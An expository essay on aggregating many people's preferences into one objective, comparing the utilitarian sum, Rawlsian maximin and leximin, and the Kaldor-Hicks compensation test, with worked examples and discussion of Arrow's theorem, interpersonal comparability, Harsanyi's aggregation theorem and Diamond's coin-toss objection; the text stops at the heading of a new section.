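# Aggregating many people's preferences into one objective: the utilitarian sum, Rawls's maximin, and whose values count

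## One decision, many preferences

Preference aggregation is the problem of combining several people's preferences into a single ranking of the options. A parliament faces it when setting a tax, and so does a family choosing where to live. People usually disagree, so whoever chooses for all of them needs a rule for combining their rankings into one. The study of such rules, social choice theory, goes back to the work of Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda on voting in eighteenth-century France. It took off in the twentieth century with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

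An ordinary ballot records at most how each voter ranks the options. Moral philosophers and welfare economists (who judge whether a policy leaves a society better off) have often wanted to use more, such as how much each person would gain or how badly off each would end up. One of their rules adds up everyone's benefit. Another ranks options by how well off the worst-off person would be. A third approves a change if the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose. These rules can give three different answers to the same question, and to see why, one has to know what the numbers in them stand for.

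### From preferences to numbers

A preference is one person's comparison of options, as when Ana prefers one plan to another. Theorists usually assume that a person's preferences are complete, meaning that she can rank any two options or call them equal, and transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates the usual argument for transitivity with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents each time she swaps a stamp for one she prefers. A dealer can keep trading her the same three stamps until she runs out of money. Both assumptions have critics. One objection to completeness is that many people could not say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

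Given a finite list of options and preferences of this orderly kind, we can represent the preferences with numbers, giving a higher number to a preferred option. Economists call these numbers utilities. If Ana prefers R to P and P to Q, we can assign R, P and Q the utilities 3, 2 and 1, or equally 1000, 5 and 4. This scale is ordinal, which means that only the order of the numbers matters. On a cardinal scale, the relative sizes of the gaps between numbers matter too. Celsius is a cardinal scale because the difference in temperature between 41 and 43 degrees is the same as between 27 and 29, even though the zero point is a convention.

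Nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as an amount of pleasure, which would make it cardinal. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and that social scientists should rely only on how people rank their options. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, refining an idea of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, recovered a cardinal scale by using preferences between gambles instead of measurements of pleasure.

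Their method assigns 0 to Ana's least preferred option, Q, and 1 to her favourite, R. She then chooses between P for certain and a lottery that yields R with probability p and Q otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and P when p is close to 0. Her utility for P is the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two. If that value is 0.75, the step from Q up to P is three times as large as the step from P up to R, in the sense that governs which risks she will take. Other end points would represent the same preferences. For example, multiplying all three utilities by 4 and adding 6 gives 10 for R, 9 for P and 6 for Q, and the lottery's expected utility still equals that of P, because 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. Any positive multiplier and any added constant would work too, so von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero.

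This kind of utility summarises which gambles a person would accept, provided her choices among gambles are consistent in the ways the theory requires. It does not measure how happy she would be, and it need not match what is good for her, since people sometimes prefer things that harm them. Writers on aggregation use "utility" for both preference satisfaction and well-being, but few philosophers think that satisfying just any preference makes a person's life go better.

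### What unanimity can settle

The Pareto principle requires only each person's own ranking of the options. It holds that one option is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. A weaker version applies only when the option is better for everyone. The principle is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle most decisions.

John Hicks's *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939) defines an optimum as an arrangement in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, and notes that there are indefinitely many optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth. If one person owns all the bread and wants every loaf, that is an optimum. So is an even split among people who like bread equally, and the Pareto principle does not rank the two.

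The Pareto principle supports little reform. Hicks pointed out that in a market economy, any ordinary change of policy changes prices, which benefits one side of the market and harms the other. The textbook case is the 1846 repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain. The repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt people who owned land. If even one landowner ended up worse off, the Pareto principle cannot endorse the repeal.

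### Three rules for the remaining cases

Write uᵢ(x) for the utility of person i under option x, and let there be n people. The utilitarian sum ranks x at least as high as y if

u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x) ≥ u₁(y) + u₂(y) + … + uₙ(y).

The rule descends from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who in 1776 made "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" the measure of right and wrong (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jeremy Bentham*). In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, printed in 1780 and published in 1789, Bentham held that a community is a fictitious body whose interest can only be the sum of its members' interests. He proposed a way to calculate that sum. For each person an act affects, one values every pleasure and pain it would bring by intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, counts the further pleasures and pains that follow from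 these, and strikes a balance. One then adds up the balances. Bentham did not expect legislators to do all this before every vote, but he thought that the closer they came to it, the more exact their judgement would be. He was adding up well-being, while modern versions of the rule often add up preference satisfaction instead.

Maximin ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person alone, so that x ranks at least as high as y if

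min(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)) ≥ min(u₁(y), …, uₙ(y)).

Maximin owes its place in ethics to the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, looked for the principles that free and rational people would accept from an initial position of equality. He disagreed with Bentham, holding that a larger total of advantages for many cannot make up for sacrifices imposed on a few. His difference principle requires social and economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged group most, and the economists Mongin and Pivato restate it as a maximin ranking of allocations by the resources people receive. They refer to resources because Rawls compared people by their primary goods, which are things useful for almost any plan of life, such as liberties, opportunities and income. A maximin formula in terms of utility is therefore closely related to his principle but not the same as it.

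Rawls also endorsed leximin, a refinement of maximin that breaks ties by the position of the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Maximin alone violates the Pareto principle because it ranks utilities of (6, 5, 4) and (7, 5, 4) as equally good, although the second is better for one person and worse for nobody. Leximin ranks the second higher.

The compensation test came out of an argument about the Corn Laws. The economist Roy Harrod had written in 1938 that the community's gain from repeal exceeded the landlords' loss only if everyone affected was treated as in some sense equal. His colleague Lionel Robbins thought economists had no justification for treating them that way. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that nobody needed the assumption. In a passage quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, from The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, he says it is enough to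 show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who suffers. He left it to politics to decide whether the landlords should actually be compensated. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* takes his short reply as the start of a "New Welfare Economics".

Hicks adopted the idea in the same year. He did not require payment either, though he was uneasy about this, and he remarked that economic progress without compensation had "accumulated a roll of victims".

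To apply the test one needs the gains and losses in money. A person's compensating variation, CV for short, is the most money that person could give up after the change and be as well off as before it. For a loser it is negative. On the money version of the test, a change passes if

CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CVₙ > 0.

This shortcut can go wrong when the change also shifts relative prices, but with prices fixed it does what Kaldor and Hicks wanted.

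### Ana, Ben and Cal

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal must share one of three plans, P, Q or R. Ana is rich and would pay 100 dollars for an extra unit of utility. Ben and Cal would each pay 10 dollars.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Ben's utility | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Cal's utility | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | **19** | 15 | 14 |
| Lowest utility | 1 | **4** | 2 |
| Dollar value, measured from Q | +310 | 0 | **+350** |

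The sum picks P, because two people do very well there and Cal's misery lowers the total by only a few units. Maximin picks Q, where the worst-off person has 4. Moving from Q to P is worth 300 dollars to Ana and 40 to Ben and costs Cal 30, for a net gain of 310 dollars. Moving from Q to R is worth 400 dollars to Ana and costs Ben 30 and Cal 20, for a net gain of 350 dollars. So the compensation test picks R, which has the lowest total utility of the three plans.

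Under R, Ana could give Ben 30 dollars and Cal 20. Ten dollars is worth one unit of utility to Ben or Cal, so the payments would return them to the 5 and 4 they had under Q. Ana would lose half a unit, leaving utilities of (9.5, 5, 4), which is better than Q by the Pareto principle. But R passes the test whether or not Ana pays, and if she keeps her money, Ben and Cal are left with 2 each.

The Pareto principle cannot choose among the plans, since every switch from one to another hurts somebody. A majority vote cannot choose either, because Ana and Ben prefer P to Q, Ben and Cal prefer Q to R, and Ana and Cal prefer R to P. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Each person's preferences are orderly, but the majority's are circular, like the stamp collector's. Arrow later proved that no method using only rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. These problems with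 rankings are one reason to use numbers.

Anyone using the numbers first has to answer two questions that are easily confused. One is who and what the table should count. Social choice theorists normally define a rule for a fixed set of people, so the rule cannot determine who belongs in the set. Add a fourth person, Dee, with utilities of 0 under P, 5 under Q and 4 under R, and the sums become 19, 20 and 18. Q now has the highest sum instead of P, although nothing about Ana, Ben or Cal has changed. People can also dispute what a row should contain. If part of Ana's 10 for R is satisfaction at Ben's bad luck, somebody has to decide whether to count that part.

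The other question is how to compare the people who are in the table. Gambles could supply each person's row, as they did for Ana, but they don't show how a unit of Ana's utility compares with a unit of Cal's. If Cal's row were multiplied by ten, to 10, 40 and 20, he would accept exactly the same gambles as before. Yet the two rules would swap choices. The sum would pick Q, with 51, and maximin would pick P, where the lowest utility is 9.

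Rescaling Cal's utility doesn't change the dollar figures, because he would pay 1 dollar for each of his new, smaller units. The dollar figures share a common scale, on which one unit of Ana's utility counts ten times as much as one of Ben's. Hicks compared the general difficulty to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. He argued that any total of their readings needs weights, and that equal weights are only one possible choice.

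The table assumes that its numbers can be compared across people, and all three verdicts depend on some such comparison. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) gives the intuitive reason for the first two rules. Without comparisons, we could not identify the worst-off person, as maximin requires, and the utilitarian claim that some people's gains outweigh other people's losses would have no meaning. The sum and maximin need different comparisons, so what justifies writing down such a table depends on the rule.

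## What each rule must be able to compare

If all we know about Cal is which gambles he prefers, his original row and the row multiplied by ten describe him equally well. The sum and maximin both give different results for the two rows, so their results depend on an arbitrary choice of scale for his utilities.

Social choice theorists turn this complaint into an invariance condition, which requires a rule to rank the options the same way under any two tables that carry the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two such tables to the same set of lengths measured in centimetres and in inches.

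Whether two tables carry the same information depends on which comparisons between people we think are meaningful. So we can test a rule by changing the numbers in a way that preserves one kind of comparison but not another, and checking whether the rule's choice changes.

### Three changes to the table

| Change to the numbers | The sum picks | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|
| None | P (19) | Q (4) |
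| Multiply Cal's by 10 | Q (51) | P (9) |
| Add 10 to Cal's | P (29) | P (9) |
| Take the natural logarithm of everyone's | Q (4.79) | Q (1.39) |

Adding 10 gives Cal 11, 14 and 12. Every plan's total rises by 10, so the sum still picks P. But Cal goes from worst-off to best-off under P, so maximin now picks P too. The change leaves Cal's gains and losses between plans the same and alters only whether he is better or worse off than Ana and Ben.

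Taking logarithms does the reverse. A bigger number has a bigger logarithm, so whoever was worst off under a plan still is, and maximin still picks Q. But the gaps between numbers change. Moving from Q to P originally raised Ana by 3 and lowered Cal by 3. In logarithms, Ana rises by 0.41 and Cal falls by 1.39, which is enough to switch the sum's choice to Q.

The utilitarian sum needs difference comparisons, which set one person's gain against another's loss, and maximin needs level comparisons, which establish who is better off than whom. The sum's ranking stays the same if we replace each person's utility uᵢ with a·uᵢ + bᵢ, where the positive multiplier a is the same for everyone and the constant bᵢ can differ from person to person. The rankings of maximin and leximin stay the same if we replace each uᵢ with φ(uᵢ), where φ is any increasing function that is the same for everyone.

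The utilitarian sum requires comparing the sizes of gains and losses, not just their order. Moving from Q to R, Ana gains 4, Ben loses 3 and Cal loses 2. Ana's gain is larger than either loss, but the losses total 5, so the sum favours Q. If Ana gained 6 instead, the order of the three differences would be the same, but the sum would favour R. Baccelli adds this qualification to the usual statement that utilitarians compare differences.

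### Arrow's theorem with utilities

Arrow's theorem applies when we allow no comparisons between people. Sen restated it for rules that take a table of utilities, with at least two people and three options, and return a complete and transitive ranking. The rule must work for every possible table. It must rank an option above any other that is worse for everyone (the weak Pareto principle). Its ranking of two options must depend only on people's utilities for those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). There must be no dictator, a person whose own ranking always becomes the social ranking. Because utilities are ordinal and not comparable between people, the social ranking must also stay the same when we change each person's numbers separately without changing their order. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions.

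To see why with only two people, suppose Ana prefers x and Ben prefers y. Independence and the strong Pareto principle together imply that the ranking of x and y depends only on each person's utility for each option, not on what the options are. If we can rescale Ana's and Ben's utilities separately without changing the ranking, we can turn this conflict into any other in which Ana prefers one option and Ben the other. So a rule that ranks Ana's preferred option higher in one such conflict must do so in all of them.

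The rule cannot declare a tie either. If it did, we could improve x slightly for both people, by so little that Ben still prefers y. This is the same kind of conflict, so the improved x would also tie with y, and therefore with the original x. But the improved x is better for both people, so a tie with the original contradicts the Pareto principle. One of the two must therefore win every conflict, which makes that person a dictator.

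Sen proved in 1970 that adding von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to the information Arrow allowed about each person does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result. His comment, which Baccelli quotes, was that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons". *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short proof. Under independence, a rule can use only two of a person's numbers at a time, and with a multiplier and a constant we can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, Cal's 1 for P and 4 for Q become 1 and 1000 if we multiply by 333 and subtract 332. A cardinal scale tells us more than a ranking only when there are at least two gaps to compare, which takes three numbers, so Cal's utilities taken two at a time tell us only which option he prefers.

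### The sum and leximin, axiom by axiom

If comparison between people is what is missing, how much changes when we allow one kind of comparison? d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) answered this in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* with characterisation theorems, each showing that exactly one rule satisfies a given list of axioms.

They required three axioms throughout. The first is independence, as in Arrow's theorem. The second is the strong Pareto principle, rather than Arrow's weaker version. The third is anonymity, which means that the ranking of the plans would stay the same if Ana and Cal exchanged their rows of utilities. Anonymity rules out dictators and any weighted sum that counts Ana twice.

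They added to these the invariance condition for differences, which gives everyone a common unit but lets each person's zero point lie anywhere. The utilitarian sum is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms.

The proof, adapted from John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty, shows that two options with equal totals must tie. Suppose Ben got 3 under R instead of 2, so that Q and R both total 15. By anonymity, we can write each plan's utilities in increasing order, as (4, 5, 6) for Q and (2, 3, 10) for R. Since zero points are arbitrary, we can subtract the same number from any one position in both lists. Subtracting the smaller entry in each position leaves (2, 2, 0) for Q and (0, 0, 4) for R.

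We then repeat the steps. Sorting the lists in increasing order gives (0, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 4), and subtracting 2 from the last position of each leaves (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). These are identical once reordered, so the plans tie. Since no step could change the ranking, Q and the altered R also tied at the start. Ben actually gets only 2 under R, so the actual R is worse than the altered one by the Pareto principle, and therefore worse than Q.

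For leximin they replaced this invariance condition with the one for levels and added two more axioms. Separability requires that people who are indifferent among all the options have no influence on the ranking, however well or badly off they are. Minimal equity is a very weak fairness requirement that excludes only leximax, which ranks options by the best-off person, breaks ties by the second best-off, and so on. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies the full list of axioms.

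d’Aspremont and Gevers collected the results in a table. "Required" marks the axioms that together single out the rule, and "holds" marks an axiom that the rule satisfies anyway.

| Axiom | Utilitarian sum | Leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | required | required |
| Strong Pareto principle | required | required |
| Anonymity | required | required |
| Separability | holds | required |
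| Minimal equity | holds | required |
| Invariance condition for differences | required | fails |
| Invariance condition for levels | fails | required |

The two rules differ only in the last two rows. Every axiom that sounds like a moral principle holds for both.

Utilitarians and their egalitarian critics disagree about more than measurement. Critics complain that the sum ignores how utility is distributed, and d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the invariance condition for differences builds this feature in. If we treat each person's zero point as arbitrary, we can't tell from the numbers who is badly off, so no rule can give those people priority. Someone could accept that condition because they think utility levels are unknowable, or because they think we know the levels but should not let them matter. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but only the second reason is a moral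 position.

### Why one rank decides

Leximin gives complete priority to the worst-off person who has any stake in the choice. Most of this priority follows from allowing only comparisons of welfare levels, rather than from an extra moral commitment.

Suppose Cal and Ben disagree about x and y while everyone else is indifferent. Cal has 2 under x and 1 under y, and Ben has 5 under x and 9 under y. Cal is worse off than Ben either way. If we move from y to x, Cal gains 1 and Ben loses 4. If only levels are comparable, only the order of these numbers matters, 1 < 2 < 5 < 9. Applying the same increasing function to everyone preserves that order, and one such function turns the numbers into 1, 1.001, 5 and 9000. So a rule that sides with Cal in the original case must also side with him when he gains a thousandth of a unit and Ben loses 8995.

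A rule that favors Ben is equally extreme. Another increasing function turns the numbers into 1, 4.9, 5 and 5.001, and the rule must then favor Ben even though he has only 0.001 at stake and Cal has 3.9. A tie would contradict the Pareto principle, for the same reason as in Arrow's theorem. A compromise that favors Cal when his stake is large and Ben when Cal's is small is also impossible, because level comparisons can't measure the size of a stake.

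With separability, the same answer applies to every conflict of this shape, whoever is involved and whatever the others have. The rule is leximin if the worse-off person always wins and leximax if the better-off person always wins. Minimal equity excludes leximax. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that the worst-off person's power is most visible when he disagrees with everyone else, since he still gets his way. They call this a dictatorship of a rank. Arrow's dictator is a particular person, but the worst-off rank can belong to Cal under one plan and to Ben under another.

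A related theorem in the survey by Blackorby and Bossert drops separability and minimal equity, keeps anonymity and the weak Pareto principle, and adds continuity, which prevents tiny changes in utility from making the ranking jump. If only utility levels can be compared, the rules that satisfy these axioms are exactly the rank dictatorships, in which one fixed rank, which can be any rank from worst-off to best-off, decides everything. For Ana, Ben and Cal, the choice is Q if the worst-off rank decides, P if the middle rank decides (it has 9 there), and R if the best-off rank decides. A separate axiom is needed to make the lowest rank the deciding one.

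### When levels and differences are both comparable

D’Aspremont and Gevers rejected the argument for leximin that ranking people from worst off to best off takes less information than measuring their gains. They thought that once we can compare people at all, any saving in information is illusory. They found it more natural to allow both kinds of comparison, and left open which other rules would then satisfy the axioms.

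Robert Deschamps and Gevers answered this question in 1978 with a theorem that Blackorby and Bossert call "quite remarkable". With three or more people, the remaining axioms require a rule either to be leximin or to agree with the sum whenever two totals differ. Adding continuity leaves only the sum. Leximin fails continuity because it ranks utilities of (1, 100) above (1, 2), but reverses the ranking if the 1 in the first pair drops even to 0.999.

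Some rules between the sum and maximin require a known zero point for utility, as well as comparisons of levels and differences. One such rule adds up the logarithms of people's utilities, which gives extra weight to gains by the worse off without giving them absolute priority. In the original table, this rule picks Q. Adding 10 to everyone's utilities leaves every comparison of levels and differences unchanged, but the rule then picks P, so its choice depends on where zero is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that prioritarian rules, which give greater weight to benefits for people at lower levels, also need this information.

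The short list of surviving rules depends on accepting the invariance conditions. One reason to question them, as Sen observed in 1977, is that they treat a change in the unit of measurement the same way as a real change in welfare. If every number in a table of welfare levels halves, either the unit has doubled or everyone has become half as well off.

*Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) gives an example in which two people have utilities of (40, 70) under one option and (50, 50) under another. A planner might choose the option with the larger total while everyone is above some threshold, say 30, but protect the worse-off person once anyone falls below it. She would choose (40, 70). If everyone's life then became half as good, she would choose (25, 25) over (20, 35). An invariance condition forbids this reasonable policy because the halved numbers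 could equally reflect a change of unit.

Morreau and Weymark propose recording the scale along with the numbers, and show that doing so leaves many more rules available. In *Ethics Without Numbers*, Nebel drops numerical utilities and works with the properties they are supposed to represent. If they are right, the theorem of Deschamps and Gevers reveals less about fairness than it appears to, because it restricts what we can do with numbers whose unit and zero have no fixed meaning.

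### Can a rule do without comparisons?

Arrow and Sen both concluded that a satisfactory rule must compare people's welfare. Most social choice theorists now reject that conclusion, because one can instead drop another condition of Arrow's theorem, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Some well-known rules then satisfy all the other conditions without assuming that utilities are comparable.

The best known is the Borda count, which also matters for AI models trained on many people's judgements. Each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins. With three plans, a person's favourite gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0. Stretching Cal's utilities doesn't change his points as long as their order stays the same.

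P, Q and R tie at 3 points each. Adding a fourth plan, S, can break the tie. If Cal ranks S just below Q while Ana and Ben rank it last, the points are 5 for P, 6 for Q, 5 for R and 2 for S, and Q wins. If instead Ana ranks S just below R while Ben and Cal rank it last, the points are 5, 5, 6 and 2, and R wins. Each person's ranking of P, Q and R is unchanged. The choice between Q and R depends on where people place S, which has no chance of winning, and independence forbids this.

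Relative utilitarianism is a similar rule for cardinal utilities. It rescales each person's numbers so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, then adds them up. P wins with 1.75, against 1.43 for Q and 1.33 for R, and multiplying Cal's row by ten makes no difference. But the result also depends on which other options are on the list. If we add a plan that gives all three people a utility of 0, Q beats P by 2.16 to 2.15. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, report that Arrow criticised the rule because adding an option that everyone considers the worst can change which one comes first.

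Baccelli argues that such rules are weak counterexamples, because dropping independence makes comparisons between people possible again. If we go from Q to P, Cal loses the whole distance between his best and worst plans, whatever unit we choose for him, and Ana gains three quarters of the distance between hers. These fractions can be compared between people without any further assumption, and relative utilitarianism adds them. The Borda count instead compares how many options each person ranks below a given one, which is a fact about people's rankings and not about how well their lives go.

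He therefore revises the old claim. On this reading, Arrow's theorem shows that a rule that satisfies the Pareto principle and has no dictator must compare people's welfare or some other personal data.

In a 2004 survey, Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond remarked that the weaker claim that social choice requires comparisons of something "may not be very profound", since even picking a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that the ban on dictators already rules out comparing people by name alone, and that what remains is informative.

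His reply is persuasive at least as a warning. Anyone who adopts the Borda count to avoid comparing Ana with Cal has decided that one place in her ranking counts as much as one place in his. That decision needs a defence, and sometimes there is none. d'Aspremont and Gevers imagine three selfish people with equal claims to a cake. Every available division gives the same person less than a third and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The other two rank the divisions in the opposite order to his and together outscore him, so the Borda count puts the division with his smallest slice at the top. A majority vote would do the same. Both methods may be acceptable for settling a vote, but they are poor ways to judge whether a division is fair.

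Baccelli also describes a way to keep independence without putting people on a common scale. If everyone's utility is positive and has a meaningful zero, we can rank the plans by multiplying utilities instead of adding them, even though each person still has a separate unit. The products are 81 for P, 120 for Q and 40 for R. Multiplying Cal's row by ten multiplies all three products by ten, so Q stays on top. This works because a meaningful zero makes ratios comparable. Cal is four times as well off under Q as under P, whatever unit we use for him. However, the ranking now depends on where each person's zero is set. If we add 10 to Cal's utilities, P has the largest product.

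These theorems show what follows if certain comparisons are meaningful, but not that any are, and Fleurbaey and Hammond criticised the approach for taking comparability as given. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to supply the missing basis for difference comparisons. They treat people's utilities as comparable when a single outside unit measures all of them. In their simplest example, the unit is a good, and t extra units of it always add t to anyone's utility, whatever else that person has. They prove that a planner who relies on such a unit, and who otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, must rank options by the utilitarian sum. Some groups of people, however, have no common unit or have several. Different units usually produce different sums, so the planner needs a further economic or ethical reason to choose among them.

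## Adding utilities

The theorem that singles out the utilitarian sum starts from a table of utilities with a common unit. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum of utilities without assuming such a table. He assumed only that each person ranks gambles consistently, that whoever chooses for everyone does so too, and that the chooser respects the Pareto principle.

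Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, think that Harsanyi's aggregation theorem filled a gap. John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had argued for utilitarianism, but they assumed that one should add up well-being across people. Harsanyi also gave an argument about an observer who might turn out to be anyone, but the aggregation theorem doesn't need this observer.

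### Three premises about gambles

The theorem assumes that each person's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. The ranking must be complete and transitive. It must also be continuous, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Finally, it must satisfy the independence axiom, which says that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. (This is not the independence of irrelevant alternatives in Arrow's theorem.) A ranking that meets these conditions yields von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

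Harsanyi then required the overall ranking of gambles, which a planner would use to choose for everybody, to obey the same axioms. His last premise was the Pareto principle, applied to gambles as well as sure outcomes.

It follows that the planner ranks gambles by the expected value of

a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x),

where uᵢ(x) is person i's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for outcome x and the weights aᵢ are positive.

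### The proof, with fruit

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem using an example in which two people receive fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 for each of them and a coconut has utility 0. Suppose an apple has utility 0.6 for Ann, which means that it is as good for her as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, and a strawberry has utility 0.8 for Bob. How good is it overall if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

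The planner needs her own scale. She gives 1 to the outcome where both get bananas and 0 to the outcome where both get coconuts. Suppose she judges the outcome where Ann gets a banana and Bob gets a coconut to be exactly as good as a 50% chance that both get bananas and a 50% chance that both get coconuts. Its overall value is then 0.5. Suppose she also gives 0.5 to the reverse outcome, where Ann gets the coconut and Bob gets the banana.

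Suppose Ann has an apple and Bob has a coconut. For Ann, the apple is as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Bob has his coconut either way. By the Pareto principle, the planner can swap the apple for this gamble without making things better or worse, so the overall value is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

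To put the two halves together, compare two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Ann: apple, Bob: strawberry | Ann: coconut, Bob: coconut |
| Opposite luck | Ann: apple, Bob: coconut | Ann: coconut, Bob: strawberry |

In either toss, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither has a reason to prefer one toss to the other, so by the Pareto principle, the tosses are equally good overall. Opposite luck has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35. If x is the value of giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, shared luck has an expected value of 0.5x. This must also equal 0.35, so x = 0.7.

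The general formula is x = w·a + v·s, where a is Ann's utility for her fruit, s is Bob's for his, and w and v are the values the planner gave to the two outcomes with one banana. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the addition comes from the laws of probability, which apply to the overall ranking because it obeys expected utility theory. The Pareto principle lets the planner swap an outcome in which two people both receive something for a gamble in which each receives it in a separate outcome.

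The proof also assumes that we can combine any outcome for Ann with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi did not state this assumption in 1955. Later versions don't need it, but their algebra is less intuitive and the weights may not be unique.

### Where the weights come from

The two values of 0.5 are the weights, and they came from the planner, not from Ann's or Bob's preferences. The premises require only that both weights be positive, and the choice of scale makes them sum to 1.

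A planner who weights Ann and Bob equally and one who gives Ann a weight of 0.9 and Bob 0.1 both satisfy every premise, but they choose differently. The first chooses the apple and strawberry, which she values at 0.7, over a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, which she values at 0.5. The second values the apple and strawberry at 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62 and the banana and coconut at 0.9, so she chooses the banana and coconut.

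Either planner could also present her rule as a plain sum, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. The second planner can multiply Ann's numbers by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1 in advance and then add them. This still favours Ann, but the weights are now hidden in the units.

The constraints on the weights depend on the version of the Pareto principle, and Pivato lists the cases in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the planner only has to be indifferent whenever everyone is, weights can be negative, so she could count Bob's satisfaction against an option. If she must also rank one gamble at least as high as another whenever everyone does, weights can't be negative but can be zero. Only the strong version makes them all positive. Even then, the weights are unique (up to a common multiplier) only if each person cares about some choice that leaves everyone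 else indifferent. If Ann and Bob agreed about everything, any split of the weight between them would produce the same ranking.

Amartya Sen objected that the weights could depend on the utilities being added. The theorem covers one fixed set of preferences, so if Ann's tastes changed, the planner could switch to new weights. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Mongin (1994) answered by proving a version for rules that must handle every possible table of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If the premises also include independence of irrelevant alternatives, the same weights must apply to every table. Equal weights require a further symmetry condition. Fixed weights also bring back the problem of Cal's arbitrary unit, because rescaling his utilities now changes his influence.

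### Diamond's coin toss

Peter Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) attacked the premise that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory. His counterexample involves one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. In Segal's *Randomization and Fairness*, the good is a kidney. If A gets it, the utilities are (1, 0), and if B gets it, they are (0, 1), so the sum is 1 either way. If a coin decides, the expected sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1, which is also 1. Harsanyi's planner therefore has no reason to toss the coin instead of giving the kidney to A.

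Many people think she does have a reason to flip the coin, since it gives B a fair chance. But they must then reject the independence axiom, which implies that if giving the kidney to A and giving it to B are equally good, a lottery between them cannot be better than either.

A planner can accept Diamond's judgement and still keep some structure. In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) replaced independence with two other conditions. The first, which contradicts independence, requires that when two options are equally good overall but people disagree about which is better, an even lottery between them is better than either. The second is weaker than independence and requires, for example, that a lottery between two equally good options at odds of one third to two thirds is as good as the same lottery with the odds reversed. Together with the Pareto principle and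 continuity, these conditions lead to a rule that multiplies people's expected utilities together as well as adding them. One such rule is U_A + U_B + U_A × U_B. It gives 1 when either patient is certain to get the kidney, about 1.22 for a lottery at one third to two thirds, and 1.25 for a fair coin.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that deliberate randomisation would lead to highly counterintuitive policies. Another problem arises after the coin has landed. Suppose it lands for A. The planner can now give A the kidney or toss again, and a rule based only on future prospects favours tossing again. To stop, she has to take into account the toss she has already made.

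The philosopher John Broome defends expected utility theory by counting the coin toss as part of the outcome. If it matters to B that he had a fair chance, then losing after a fair toss is better for him than being passed over without one. If losing this way has a utility of 0.1 instead of 0, the sum of utilities from tossing the coin rises to 1.1, so a planner who adds utilities should toss it.

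Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, see some truth in this but doubt that it settles the matter, because someone still has to say how to redescribe the outcomes and show that the new descriptions don't lead to contradictions. This could be hard because the fruit proof puts any outcome into any gamble, whereas "loses after a fair toss" cannot be the result of a gamble in which B never had a chance. Broome's reply saves the sum in the kidney case, but it makes it harder to justify recombining outcomes as freely as the proof does.

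### When people agree because their beliefs differ

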